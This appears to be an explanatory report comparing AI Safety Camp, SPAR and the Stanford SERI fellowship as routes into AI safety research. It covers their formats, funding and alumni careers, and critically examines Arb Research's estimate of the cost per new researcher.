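# AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Other Low-Cost Research Programs as Talent Pipelines

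## How do these programs work, and what do they cost?

AI Safety Camp (AISC), the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) and the summer fellowship of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) are short programs in which newcomers to AI safety work on a research project. AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and includes both technical and policy work. AISC and SPAR run online for about three months, alongside a job or a degree. The SERI fellowship is a full-time summer at Stanford. People in the field often describe such programs as part of a talent pipeline, the sequence of courses, projects, fellowships and jobs through which people enter AI safety research. Some organizers find that description too linear. *Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) calls AISC part talent funnel and part incubator, since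 experienced researchers also use it to start new collaborations.

These programs arose because more people want to enter the field than its selective full-time programs can take. They are usually compared with MATS, a selective, full-time research program in which established researchers mentor participants. *MATS Residency Winter 2027* (Waudo, 2026) describes that round as a fully funded residency for applicants worldwide.

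Student organizers at Berkeley, who launched their version of SPAR in 2023, saw that technically strong students had no obvious next step after an introductory course, though such courses had spread to many universities. Student groups that tried to run research projects themselves ran short of organizers and supervisors. MATS mostly used well-established researchers as mentors, but the Berkeley students thought that graduate students and some MATS participants could mentor too. The shortage they describe is mainly of mentor time, and AISC and SPAR deal with it in different ways.

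### AI Safety Camp

AISC began in 2018 with in-person camps and later moved online. In early 2024, its organizers were still considering returning to in-person camps if they could find the money.

A research lead now proposes each project and then works on it with a team. Research leads are often not established researchers, whereas a mentor is a more experienced researcher who supervises newcomers without necessarily doing the project's daily work. The *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* for edition 11 (which uses the term "project lead") requires only modest experience. One year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organization, or a completed program such as MATS or an earlier AISC is enough. A participant can therefore lead a team the winter after joining one.

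The organizers chose this model partly because sorting team applications had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant had the skills a particular project needed, but a project lead usually can. The organizers also don't have to compete with other programs for mentors, because they look for people who might become well-known researchers later.

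A round takes about seven months from the first deadline to the last talk. For edition 11, people who applied to lead a project by September 28, 2025 got at least one call with an organizer and had until October 19 to improve their proposals. The organizers judged the improved versions. They posted the accepted projects on November 1, took applications for the teams until November 23 and gave the leads until December 21 to choose, according to the calendar on AI Safety Camp's website. After an opening weekend in January, the teams worked for 14 weeks, meeting weekly and otherwise setting their own hours. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)* lists a workload of 10 hours a week and 27 public projects. The round closed with presentations at an online conference in late April 2026. What teams produce by the end of a round varies a lot. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*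 mentions published papers, resources for other people in the field and grants for follow-up research.

Edition 9 of AI Safety Camp, in early 2024, had about 130 participants on 26 projects, though one organizer has put the number of participants at 150. Edition 10 received 405 applications for 32 projects, and Remmelt and colleagues report that applications rose 65 percent from the previous year. Edition 11 was smaller, with 27 projects.

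Since edition 9, AISC has had a separate stream for projects that aim to stop or pause AI development. Remmelt Ellen, a long-time organizer, coordinates this stream, while Robert Kralisch handles conceptual and technical research. Ellen works on arguments that very advanced AI cannot be controlled. Leads in the stop/pause stream must have overseen similar work or have a solid plan to recruit teammates who have. For instance, someone who wants to help tech workers build bargaining power needs experience organizing them.

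AI Safety Camp's organizers accept proposals they don't consider a priority themselves, as long as the project could plausibly make AI safer under some reasonable assumptions. They refuse projects that would make AI systems more capable. This is a loose filter. In edition 9, which the organizers ran as volunteers, they turned down a third of the stop/pause proposals and a fifth of the rest, and they admitted that they had settled for good enough because they lacked time. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen promises a stricter check of each project's research assumptions.

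### SPAR

SPAR also puts newcomers on a three-month project, but under a mentor. It took its name and much of its method from a program run by Stanford AI Alignment, a student group. In spring 2023, students at Berkeley brought together 38 participants and 12 researchers from organizations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic to work on about a dozen projects. Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford then ran SPAR jointly for students around the world. They took applications in two waves because the universities' calendars differ, according to SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. Kairos, which runs programs to bring people into AI safety, took over SPAR with the spring 2025 round.

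SPAR has since grown quickly, offering 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that fall and more than 130 in spring 2026, when it added biosecurity. In January 2026, Kairos told applicants that the spring round was probably the only one until the fall (*Kairos's Quick takes*, 2026).

A SPAR round starts with a call for mentors. *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* (agucova, 2024) lists graduate students, academics, independent researchers and people who have been through a full-time program like MATS as eligible. Mentors who propose a project commit to nothing until they accept a mentee. Kairos can pay for computing. It expected most mentors in spring 2025 to give 2 to 12 hours a week, depending on how many mentees they took and how closely they wanted to supervise them. For spring 2026, SPAR's *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda* gives a range of 2 to 10 hours a week.

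Mentees then apply to particular projects, and each mentor picks his or her own mentees. In fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13 percent got a place, compared with 20 percent of those who applied to three to five and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR uses these numbers to encourage people to apply widely, which seems right, though the gain per application is smaller than it looks. If every application within each group had the same chance, the success rate per application would be roughly 9 percent for people who sent one or two and about 5 percent for people who sent six to ten.

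Many SPAR projects don't require research experience. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months, with the option to extend, and present their results at a Demo Day that AI safety organizations attend.

Garg (2026) collected the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, AISC and another fellowship called Pivotal for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, and suggests reading each project as a bet by the field on how to train its next researchers. A conventional research program would be unlikely to host some of AISC's projects. One edition 11 team set out to start a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI, and another planned to contact artists, teachers and religious leaders to unite campaigns against AI's harms. Other teams in the same edition did more familiar research, such as testing when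 "probes" (simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity) fail, or simulating a market in permits for large training runs. SPAR's subjects overlap with AISC's, but the mix is different. Its spring 2026 projects covered AI safety, governance, security and biosecurity, with mentors from organizations such as Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### The SERI fellowship

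The SERI fellowship has less in common with the other two than they have with each other. It lasts ten weeks, it is full-time and in person, it pays, and only Stanford students can apply. It also covers all existential risks, which SERI defines as risks that could cause the collapse of human civilization. A fellow may work on nuclear war, pandemics or climate change and never touch AI, so a count of SERI fellows is not a count of people trained in AI safety. (MATS was for a time called SERI MATS, but it is a different program.)

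The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative offered each summer 2026 fellow a stipend of $8,000. Applications closed in March, interviews followed spring break, and offers were due around April 15. At least 164 people applied. The program ran from June 22 to August 28 and provided working space on campus and weekly seminars. Each fellow had a mentor, who could be a faculty member, a postdoctoral researcher or an industry expert, for weekly advice on the project and its design. Fellows finished with a poster and a presentation. The 2025 round was the same length, had the same kind of mentoring and was also open only to Stanford students, according to the initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*.

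| | AISC | SPAR | SERI fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | About 10 a week | 5–20 a week | Full-time |
| Length | 14 weeks of project work | Three months | Ten weeks |
| Place | Online | Online | Stanford campus |
| Pay | Small stipends when funds allow | No advertised stipend; computing costs available | $8,000 |
| Selection | Organizers choose projects, leads choose teams | Each mentor chooses mentees | Application and interview; Stanford students only |
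| Who supervises | Research lead, who works in the team | Mentor, 2–10 hours a week | Mentor, with weekly advising |
| Scale | 27 public projects (2026) | 130+ projects (spring 2026) | At least 164 applicants (2026) |

The programs provide quite different amounts of research practice. An AISC team member who works 10 hours a week does about 140 hours of research in total, a SPAR mentee does between 65 and 260, and a SERI fellow who works 40 hours a week does 400.

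SPAR's low cost also depends on mentors' time, which doesn't appear in a budget. One round has 130 projects, each taking 2 to 10 mentor hours a week, so it uses roughly 3,000 to 17,000 hours from people who could be doing their own research. Mentors get help with their projects in return, so not all of that time is lost to research.

### AISC's money

AISC's finances have been precarious for years. The camp had received money from FTX, and after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, the organizers set aside $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back. In June 2023 they froze a year's worth of salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator had to leave, and Ellen and Linda Linsefors, another organizer, ran edition 9 as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which funds work on the long-term survival of humanity, but that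 money was reserved for participants' stipends.

So they asked the public for help, and said edition 10 depended on it. A bare version would cost $58,000, almost all of it for two organizers' salaries over four months, and would give the teams no continuous support. A normal version would cost $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends. In the twelve months to December 2024, Remmelt and colleagues raised $103,000, much closer to the cost of the bare version: $65,500 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, $7,500 from other private donors, and $30,000 in preliminary grants from SFF, which made no main grant.

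The larger funders had mostly not funded the camp. An evaluator who had assessed it for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had paid for early camps, told the organizers that most of the edition 9 projects did not greatly interest him. The organizers thought the grant programs of Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, did not fit a camp that had no university affiliation and was not highly selective. Ellen had also publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and conceded that this had not helped. The breadth of the projects may also make fundraising harder. One commenter on the edition 11 appeal suggested letting donors pay for technical research but not advocacy, or the reverse. Ellen replied that dividing stipends this way would be burdensome to administer, and that separate fundraising could cause conflict within the camp.

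The organizers told donors that edition 11 could support 10 projects without a full program for $15,000, run 25 projects for $40,000, add an organizer and run 35 for $70,000, or pay stipends on 40 for $300,000. The stipends would be $1,500 for a research lead and $1,000 for a team member. Even the $300,000 budget comes to about $2,000 for each of some 150 participants, a quarter of what Stanford pays each SERI fellow, before counting Stanford's staff costs. The cost per new researcher is higher, since not every participant becomes one. The program is cheap partly because most of the people in it are unpaid. Edition 11 went ahead with 27 projects, and the organizers had no money for stipends when they recruited its research leads.

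The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since resumed its support for AI Safety Camp (AISC) through a matching pledge, in which a funder commits to match outside donations to an organization at a set rate. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Its pledge to AISC matched donations one to one and ran until March 31, 2026. During its donation drive, AISC told donors that SFF would otherwise hold the matching money for a while and then spend it elsewhere. If so, a donation brought the camp matching money it would not otherwise have received.

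The appeal for edition 12 set a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000, though Ellen put basic operating costs at up to $126,000. The Manifund campaign had raised nothing with 41 days left before the March 6 deadline. The unclaimed part of the match later fell from $90,000 to $50,000, which suggests that donors had given about $40,000 and that the camp could expect about $80,000 including the match. Judging by earlier budgets, that is enough for a modest edition, but it is unclear whether edition 12 has secured its funding.

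The LTFF is closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers decided to step back partly because they consider their other work more valuable. They will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons. The rest will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lundin's *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announced in August 2026. The closure affects AISC's participants as well as its organizers, because the LTFF made follow-up grants of $3,000 to $125,000 to projects that began at the camp. The new fund plans to keep making small grants to individuals and to accept applications at any time.

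## How many new researchers does AI Safety Camp produce, and at what price?

The main assessment of what donations to AISC buy was published in January 2024, and the organizers commissioned it from Arb Research, a research consultancy. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) estimate that 5 to 10 percent of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. A day later, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) quoted this cost to prospective donors in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*.

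### How Arb counted

Sam Holton, who led the work, chose to count new researchers because of a simple model from the economics of growth. In this model, a field's output is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity, and a factor between 0 and 1 for how well their skills match their projects. Only the number of researchers has no ceiling, and a camp that lasts a few months probably can't change the other three factors for long. The second reason is better, because a 10 percent gain in any factor raises output by 10 percent, and the ceilings only matter to a field that is close to them.

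Arb surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, from a total of 249 people. It also looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended camps 4 to 6. Those camps all ran online, which made them easier to compare, and they were long enough ago for participants to have published something since.

Arb counted someone as a new researcher if they had no publication on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, excluding the camp project and work that followed from it. Of the 101 people, 21 (20.8 percent) met this definition. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that none of the 21 would have published without AISC. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9 percent) whose careers had plausibly turned toward AI safety after the camp.

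The test can wrongly include people, because a paper about AI in general is enough to pass the first step. It also wrongly excludes people who went into policy or engineering and never published, as well as experienced machine learning researchers who moved to safety because of AISC. Many participants were not beginners. Of the 101, 48 had some publication in AI or AI safety, so 27 of them were people who had published before the camp or whose only publication was their camp project.

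In the survey, four of the 24 respondents (16.7 percent) said AISC had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also worked out the figure on the assumption that the camp had converted none of the people who didn't reply. That gives four of 249, or 1.6 percent. (Elsewhere the assessment mentions five respondents for whom the camp was pivotal, which would make the two rates about 21 and 2 percent.)

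Arb considered 7.9 percent the most reasonable of these numbers. Holton saw a 70 percent chance that the conversion rate would be 5 to 10 percent if the camp continued unchanged. The findings surprised him because he had expected to find almost nobody whose path AISC had really changed.

The price does not include the smaller benefits that the survey also asked about. Fourteen of the 20 respondents had listed their AISC work on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. Projects that grew out of the camp had raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants.

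### From a rate to a price

The cost formula is simple:

cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (participants × conversion rate)

Arb assumed 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000. If 10 percent of participants become new researchers, the camp produces ten a year, at $6,000 each on the smallest budget and $30,000 each on the largest. If 5 percent do, it produces five, at $12,000 to $60,000 each. Arb called $6,000 the optimistic estimate and $60,000 the pessimistic one, and used $12,000 to $30,000 as its headline range.

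This narrowing is hard to justify. The middle results pair the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. That pairing would make sense if stipends and extra support raised the conversion rate, but Arb had no evidence that they do. The full range of $6,000 to $60,000 is a fairer summary of its assumptions.

Even the full range leaves out sampling error. Eight people out of 101 is a small count, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 4 to 15 percent. Only the table's rows for 5 and 10 percent are Arb's. The other rows put different rates into the same formula.

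| Conversion rate | Where the rate comes from | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Top of the confidence interval | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | Top of Arb's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 participants | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 5% | Bottom of Arb's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 4% | Bottom of the confidence interval | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 1.6% | 4 of 249, no converts among those who didn't reply | $37,000 | $187,000 |

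The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because it assumes that every new researcher answered the survey. AISC's budget has also tended to be closer to the small one than the large one. If AISC spent the $103,000 it raised in 2024 on 100 participants, each new researcher would cost about $10,000 to $21,000 at Arb's rates.

The price covers only what donors pay. If each participant puts in about 100 hours and one in ten or one in twenty becomes a researcher, the camp uses 1,000 to 2,000 hours of unpaid work per new researcher. The current format takes 140 hours, which raises the range to 1,400 to 2,800. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, put that program's stipends at $30 to $50 an hour. At those rates, 1,000 to 2,000 hours would cost $30,000 to $100,000, which is at least as much as the camp spends in each of Arb's four cases. Some participants who don't become researchers still learn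 useful skills, and some find out fairly quickly that research doesn't suit them.

### Objections to the count

Arb disclosed a conflict of interest. The organizers paid $10,000 for the study. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended AISC and had friends in its community, and they and the organizers commented on a draft. Leech was also one of the survey respondents who credited the camp with their move into the field. When Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, commented under Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors's appeal that the study was not independent, Ellen agreed that people should take it with a grain of salt. He added that Leech had deliberately stood back and put Holton, who had no connection to AISC, in charge. That helps, but it is still awkward to tell a paying client that its program doesn't work. Arb had the most room to be generous when it cut the count from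 21 people to eight, which required judging individual careers, and it chose the stricter figure.

Jan Kulveit, another researcher in the field, thought the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one thing. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the data on camps 4 to 6 more than the survey. Leech agreed that the main estimate probably doesn't generalize beyond the online camps. AISC had mostly encouraged him to take himself seriously as a researcher, and he thought this would work perhaps 20 times better in person.

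This answers Kulveit about past camps, but the price is for future ones. Arb took a conversion rate from camps with a few dozen participants each and applied it to camps of 100, which research leads with quite modest experience now run. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated AISC for the LTFF, thought well of the fund's grants to early camps but gave that record less weight because he found the later research leads markedly weaker. His view of the projects is disputed, but if he was right, the old conversion rate is probably too high for the new camps.

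Arb also had no comparison group. It acknowledged that AISC attracts people who already care about AI safety and may not have needed the camp. Excluding those with research experience only partly fixes this, because inexperienced people also enter the field by other routes. If 5 percent of similar people would have started publishing on AI safety without AISC, and Arb's eight include them, the true conversion rate would be 2.9 percent, and the cost per new researcher would be about $21,000 on the small budget and $103,000 on the large one. A fairly cheap check would be to look up what happened to applicants the camp narrowly rejected. With hundreds of applications in a round, there should be enough of them.

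Kwa also objected that a count of researchers is the wrong measure. Research impact is heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for most of the value, so he wanted someone to add up the value of alumni's later work. Arb had avoided judging quality because it is so hard to do, and listed it as a task for later. Linda Linsefors accepted that the heavy tail matters, but was unsure how well AISC's most successful alumni would have done without it. Kwa seems right about the measure, because most of the value could come from one or two of the eight converts, and an average price per convert would not show this.

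### Conversion and acceleration

In a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Kidd mainly criticized it for counting conversion and ignoring acceleration, which means helping people who would have entered the field anyway to do so sooner or better prepared. Kidd believes MATS has much of its effect this way. MATS recommends that applicants first complete an introductory course, and many of those it rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers.

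The comparison between the programs depends almost entirely on which of the two measures is used. Linsefors guessed that MATS costs about $50,000 per participant, including the stipend, compared with $600 to $3,000 at AISC. Even if every MATS participant were a convert, each would cost about $50,000, well above Arb's headline price for AISC. A program that takes people who are already committed will always look bad on cost per convert, however much it improves their work.

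AISC also accelerates people's careers, but Arb's method doesn't count that. It leaves out the eight respondents who felt only a nudge and the 13 people Arb removed between its first figure and its second. Ariel Gil's work at AI Standards Lab began as a camp project. In a testimonial used in AISC's fundraising for edition 11, Gil guessed that full-time work in the field would have come at least a year later without the project.

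Arb also left out project leads. Kidd thinks the field's growth depends largely on how many people can define and run a useful project, and some MATS alumni have told the program that AISC and SPAR helped them learn to do this. Holton agreed that this deserved a follow-up, and explained that Arb had treated effects it couldn't measure as negligible to keep the estimate conservative. The estimate is conservative in this respect, but not in its lack of a comparison group.

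Several people have attended both AISC and MATS, so it is unclear how much credit each program deserves for them. If both programs count the same person in full, the field appears to have gained two researchers instead of one. Kidd proposes judging each program by how well it performs its own stage of the pipeline, and giving more money to whichever stage is the bottleneck. Linsefors rejects this because AISC's participants are at very different points in their careers and some return for a second camp. She prefers to ask alumni how much each program mattered to them.

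### Compared with paying a researcher

Arb also considered whether a funder would do better to support researchers already in the field. It used the LTFF's grants database to calculate that supporting an AI safety researcher cost about $80,000 a year. Grants for "upskilling", which pay people while they study and practice, cost $53,000 a year. Even if every upskilling grant produced a researcher the field would otherwise have lost, AISC's price would be similar or lower.

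But the camp is only an early step, as Arb pointed out. Based on Arb's headline range, someone who joins the field through AISC and then spends a year on an upskilling grant has cost donors $65,000 to $83,000.

Arb compared paying $80,000 for one more year of an existing researcher with paying about $40,000 for a new one. It didn't derive the $40,000, which is higher than its own headline price. Holton leaned toward the new researcher, partly because a company or a government might pay for the rest of that person's career. If the original funder has to keep paying, the new researcher's project displaces another one, and the gain is only the difference in value between them. One commenter pointed out that the displaced project is the weakest one above the funding bar, and Holton agreed. Creating researchers is therefore a good use of money if funders have more money than good projects, but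 a poor one if money is short. Arb could not tell which was the case.

Kidd called the comparison a false equivalence, because researchers have to be trained before anyone can fund them. He thought the number of researchers was limited mainly by training and mentorship, and secondarily by money. He expected that giving all of MATS's money to the LTFF for independent researchers would achieve much less. Linsefors was less sure that training was the main limit, but said that if it was, both programs should get more money.

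Kidd's argument is a convincing defense of training in general. It supports AISC less clearly, because its force there depends on how much good training people get from about a hundred hours with a research lead who may be learning on the job.

### Quality-adjusted research years

A price per researcher does not distinguish a brilliant scientist who stays for 30 years from an average one who leaves after two. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses models built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, measures research in a unit meant to reflect such differences, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

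A year of a professor's work counts as ten QARYs, and a year of an engineer's or PhD student's work counts as a tenth of one. The value rises with the relevance of the topic and falls with the chance that the person will leave AI. The model also discounts research by 20 percent for each year in the future, on the theory that early work in a growing field has more influence. It multiplies these factors, adds up the result over a career of up to 60 years, and subtracts what the person would have produced without the program.

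In the simplest example, a $200,000 program moves ten undergraduates from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a research scientist and would work as one from year 2 to year 60. Without discounting, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

When a commenter mentioned this model, Holton tried it on AISC. He assumed that a new researcher does ten QARYs of work and costs $30,000, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. Joel Becker, another commenter, objected that some of AISC's alumni are engineers, who count for only a tenth as much as scientists. He also objected that ten discounted years is impossible at a discount of 20 percent a year, because even an endless career adds up to only five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on).

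Holton accepted both points. He discounted ten years of work to about 4.5 and counted only the half of new researchers who he assumed would become scientists. This lowered his estimate to 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that the estimate halves again, to about 37, if new researchers take three years to get started.

Holton's first figure, 333, was close to the model's result for undergraduate research stipends (340). He had thought it similar to the result for a summer course that CAIS used to run for undergraduates, but that course scored only 19. At 75, AISC scores below a student group at a top university (140) and a year's funding for a talented scientist (170), but above five years' funding for a PhD student (35).

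This ranking is unreliable. If a new researcher costs $12,000 instead of $30,000, AISC's figure rises from 75 to about 190, above the scientist's. The relevance of the research matters even more. According to the same analysis, reasonable people could disagree about relevance enough to change a program's score a thousandfold. Holton's estimate doesn't adjust for it.

If research is discounted by a fifth for each year of delay, starting a career one year earlier is worth about a fifth of a new career. If AISC gave each of the 13 people whom Arb removed a one-year head start, that would be worth 2.6 converts on top of the eight, an increase of about a third. So at AISC, acceleration would probably matter more than conversion only if it saved people several years or made them much better researchers.

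### Later evidence

In January 2024, Linsefors expected a second report from Arb, with interviews in which the most successful alumni would estimate how much AISC had mattered to them, but it does not seem to have come out. Two years later, in its appeal for edition 12, AI Safety Camp referred donors to lists of project outputs and mentioned no newer assessment. Donors can use a list like *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* to judge the work, but not to learn what the participants would have done otherwise. Linsefors also pointed to two older evaluations that AISC had not paid for, a survey about resources for learning alignment and a set of interviews with people from the camp. These found that people liked AISC, but they didn't estimate a conversion rate.

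Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a source with no stake in the camp, reports on a 2023 survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The survey asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. AISC is not on the published list of common answers, which includes influences that only five people named.

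This counts only slightly against the camp. MATS got just six mentions, and the survey covered other risks besides AI. If Arb's 7.9 percent held for all 249 earlier participants, AISC had produced about 20 new researchers. To reach five mentions, a quarter of them would have had to take part in the survey and put the camp among their top four influences.

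## Where have the alumni gone, and how much is due to the programs?

AISC's organizers keep a list of jobs their alumni have taken. Kairos has published a single total for all its programs, and the public record of the early SERI fellowships is mostly project titles. None of these sources includes a comparison group.

### AI Safety Camp's list

In December 2024, Remmelt and colleagues told donors that AISC alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organizations. The largest group was at Apollo Research, which two alumni co-founded and where four others had worked. Conjecture had hired three. Redwood Research, Timaeus, GovAI and the campaign group PauseAI had hired two each. Seven alumni had been at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though six of them were scholars or interns.

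The itemized list doesn't quite match the total of 43. The entries marked as jobs add up to 29, or 41 with the interns, scholars and one contractor, and the list also includes at least 16 founders. So the 43 probably includes some internships or founders. The organizers say that Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab grew out of conversations at the camp.

The list covers only positions the organizers knew about. AI Safety Camp acknowledged in its appeal for edition 10 that it had not done a comprehensive survey. In early 2024, Ellen had missed several alumni at Apollo until one of them, Lucius Bushnaq, told him, and he still planned to check everyone's LinkedIn profile. The list excludes PhD students and independent researchers. It also has no dates, so a reader can't tell who still holds the job listed or who was already in the field before the camp.

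It doesn't give the number of participants either. The first eight editions had 251, and AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* gives 159 for edition 9, somewhat above the organizers' other figures. That makes 43 jobs among about 410 participants, or 10 percent. Participants in edition 9 had only a few months to find work, and without them the rate is 17 percent. But when Holton and Yagudin surveyed alumni, 17 of the 24 who replied (71 percent) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. The placement rate therefore depends heavily on which people are included and what qualifies as working in the field.

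How well the camp has done also depends on which jobs count as good. The organizers consider positions at OpenAI net negative and are seriously concerned about positions at other companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), but their list includes a job at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind. By their own standards, some of the 43 may count against the camp. Other people would object to different entries, such as the founder of Stop AI.

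Projects begun at the camp had received $1.4 million in later grants, up from the $613,000 reported in the edition 10 appeal. Three of the eleven projects on the list received 83 percent of the money: $594,000 for policy proposals on high-risk AI, $305,000 for work on why advanced AI may be inherently unsafe, and $240,000 for modeling cooperation. Ellen's project on uncontrollable AI also received exactly $305,000, so it is probably the second of these. The median project got $30,000. Only nine of the 74 teams from the first eight editions are on the list.

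There doesn't seem to be a newer total. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* mentions that some projects in 2025 helped team members move to full-time safety work, but doesn't give a number.

### Six careers

Bushnaq is probably the best case for the camp. He attended camp 6, where his team worked on modularity in neural networks, and the LTFF then gave the team $125,000 to continue. By January 2024 he was a research scientist at Apollo. He says that the camp got him into the field and that he knows of no other formal program that could have replaced it. He also connects ideas he developed at the camp to Apollo's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models.

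Jacques Thibodeau had just left his job when he joined AISC, and he spent four months studying and working on his project. His mentors spent a lot of time at EleutherAI, an online research group, so he started spending time there too, which led him to take an introductory AI safety course alongside the camp. He then did two stages of MATS and about a year of independent research, and in January 2024 he had eight and a half months of funding left. Catalyze Impact later listed him as the founder of a for-profit AI safety startup in the Bay Area. Thibodeau credits AISC with his start, but by his own account each step led to the next, and it is hard to say which he could have skipped.

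Gavin Leech, who was doing a PhD in AI at Bristol in January 2024, called the encouragement he got from AI Safety Camp a "hero licence". He guessed that perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed it. He suspected that people who need it should count for somewhat less in an impact estimate, because independence and conviction are so valuable in research.

The evidence that AISC brought Fabien Roger and Alex Mallen into the field is weaker, because their records show only that they entered it after the camp. Both were among the eight people in Arb's stricter count. Arb considered Roger, then at Redwood Research, typical of the eight and Mallen, then at EleutherAI, the most impactful.

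Erik Leklem, a participant in edition 11, worked on national security and AI governance for the US government. In a comment on Ellen's appeal for edition 12, he said the camp was a big part of "further activating" him to leave for AI safety. He was evidently on his way already, and a list of alumni's jobs would not show that difference between him and Bushnaq.

### SPAR and the SERI fellowship

Kairos (2026) identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. It had an AI agent search for past participants, then checked each result by hand and kept only organizations it considered mission-aligned. The total covers SPAR, a fellowship for organizers of university groups, and other programs, and Kairos gives no separate figure for SPAR. In a job advertisement, Kairos says it trained more than 1,000 people in just under two years. If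 the two numbers cover the same people, the 80 are at most 8 percent of those trained, though many had only recently finished.

Kairos believes it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of the 80, because many had taken part only in Kairos programs and because it surveys participants before and after. This makes it less likely that another program deserves the credit, but it doesn't show that these people would have stayed out of the field without Kairos. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants told Kairos that recent events, such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had triggered their interest. Kairos also thinks its most promising participants now start doing useful work within 5 to 9 months, compared with the 1 to 3 years it used to expect. It attributes this mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which SPAR did not create.

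SPAR's website has testimonials and mentions job offers, but it has no placement rate and no count of mentees who went on to other fellowships or became mentors. One mentee received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the program and felt that SPAR had helped.

Even less is public about SERI fellows. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* page lists nine featured projects without naming the fellows. Three are clearly about AI, including *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on inferring what several agents want from their behavior. The others cover subjects such as bird flu, nuclear risk in South Asia, and what people could eat if something blocked out the sun. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, which recommends the initiative to donors, mentions earlier projects on the nuclear hotline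 and on how suddenly AI might take off. It warns that the effect on careers will be slow and hard to measure, since an undergraduate may need many years to reach an influential position.

AISC's numbers would be a poor substitute for the missing data, because SPAR's mentees usually work under more experienced researchers than AISC's teams do, and most of the SERI projects featured in 2021 were not about AI.

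### Dividing the credit

The overlap between programs extends beyond AISC and MATS. Chris Leong, who appears in the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, led an AISC project on AI advisors and continued the research as an ERA fellow. He had also completed three other programs, taught on two courses and helped build the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand.

Commenting on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS mentioned the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Each program's share is its average contribution over every order in which the programs could be added. Suppose someone has a 10 percent chance of becoming a researcher with neither AISC nor MATS, 30 percent with AISC alone, 40 percent with MATS alone and 80 percent with both. AISC adds 20 percentage points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after MATS, so its share is 30.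 MATS adds 30 if it is added first and 50 if it is added after AISC, so its share is 40. The two shares sum to 70, the total increase from both programs.

If each program's organizers instead claimed everything that would have been lost without it, AISC's organizers would claim 40 points and MATS's would claim 50, a total of 90 points of credit for a gain of 70. The Shapley value fixes the double counting, but it requires four probabilities that nobody knows for any real person.

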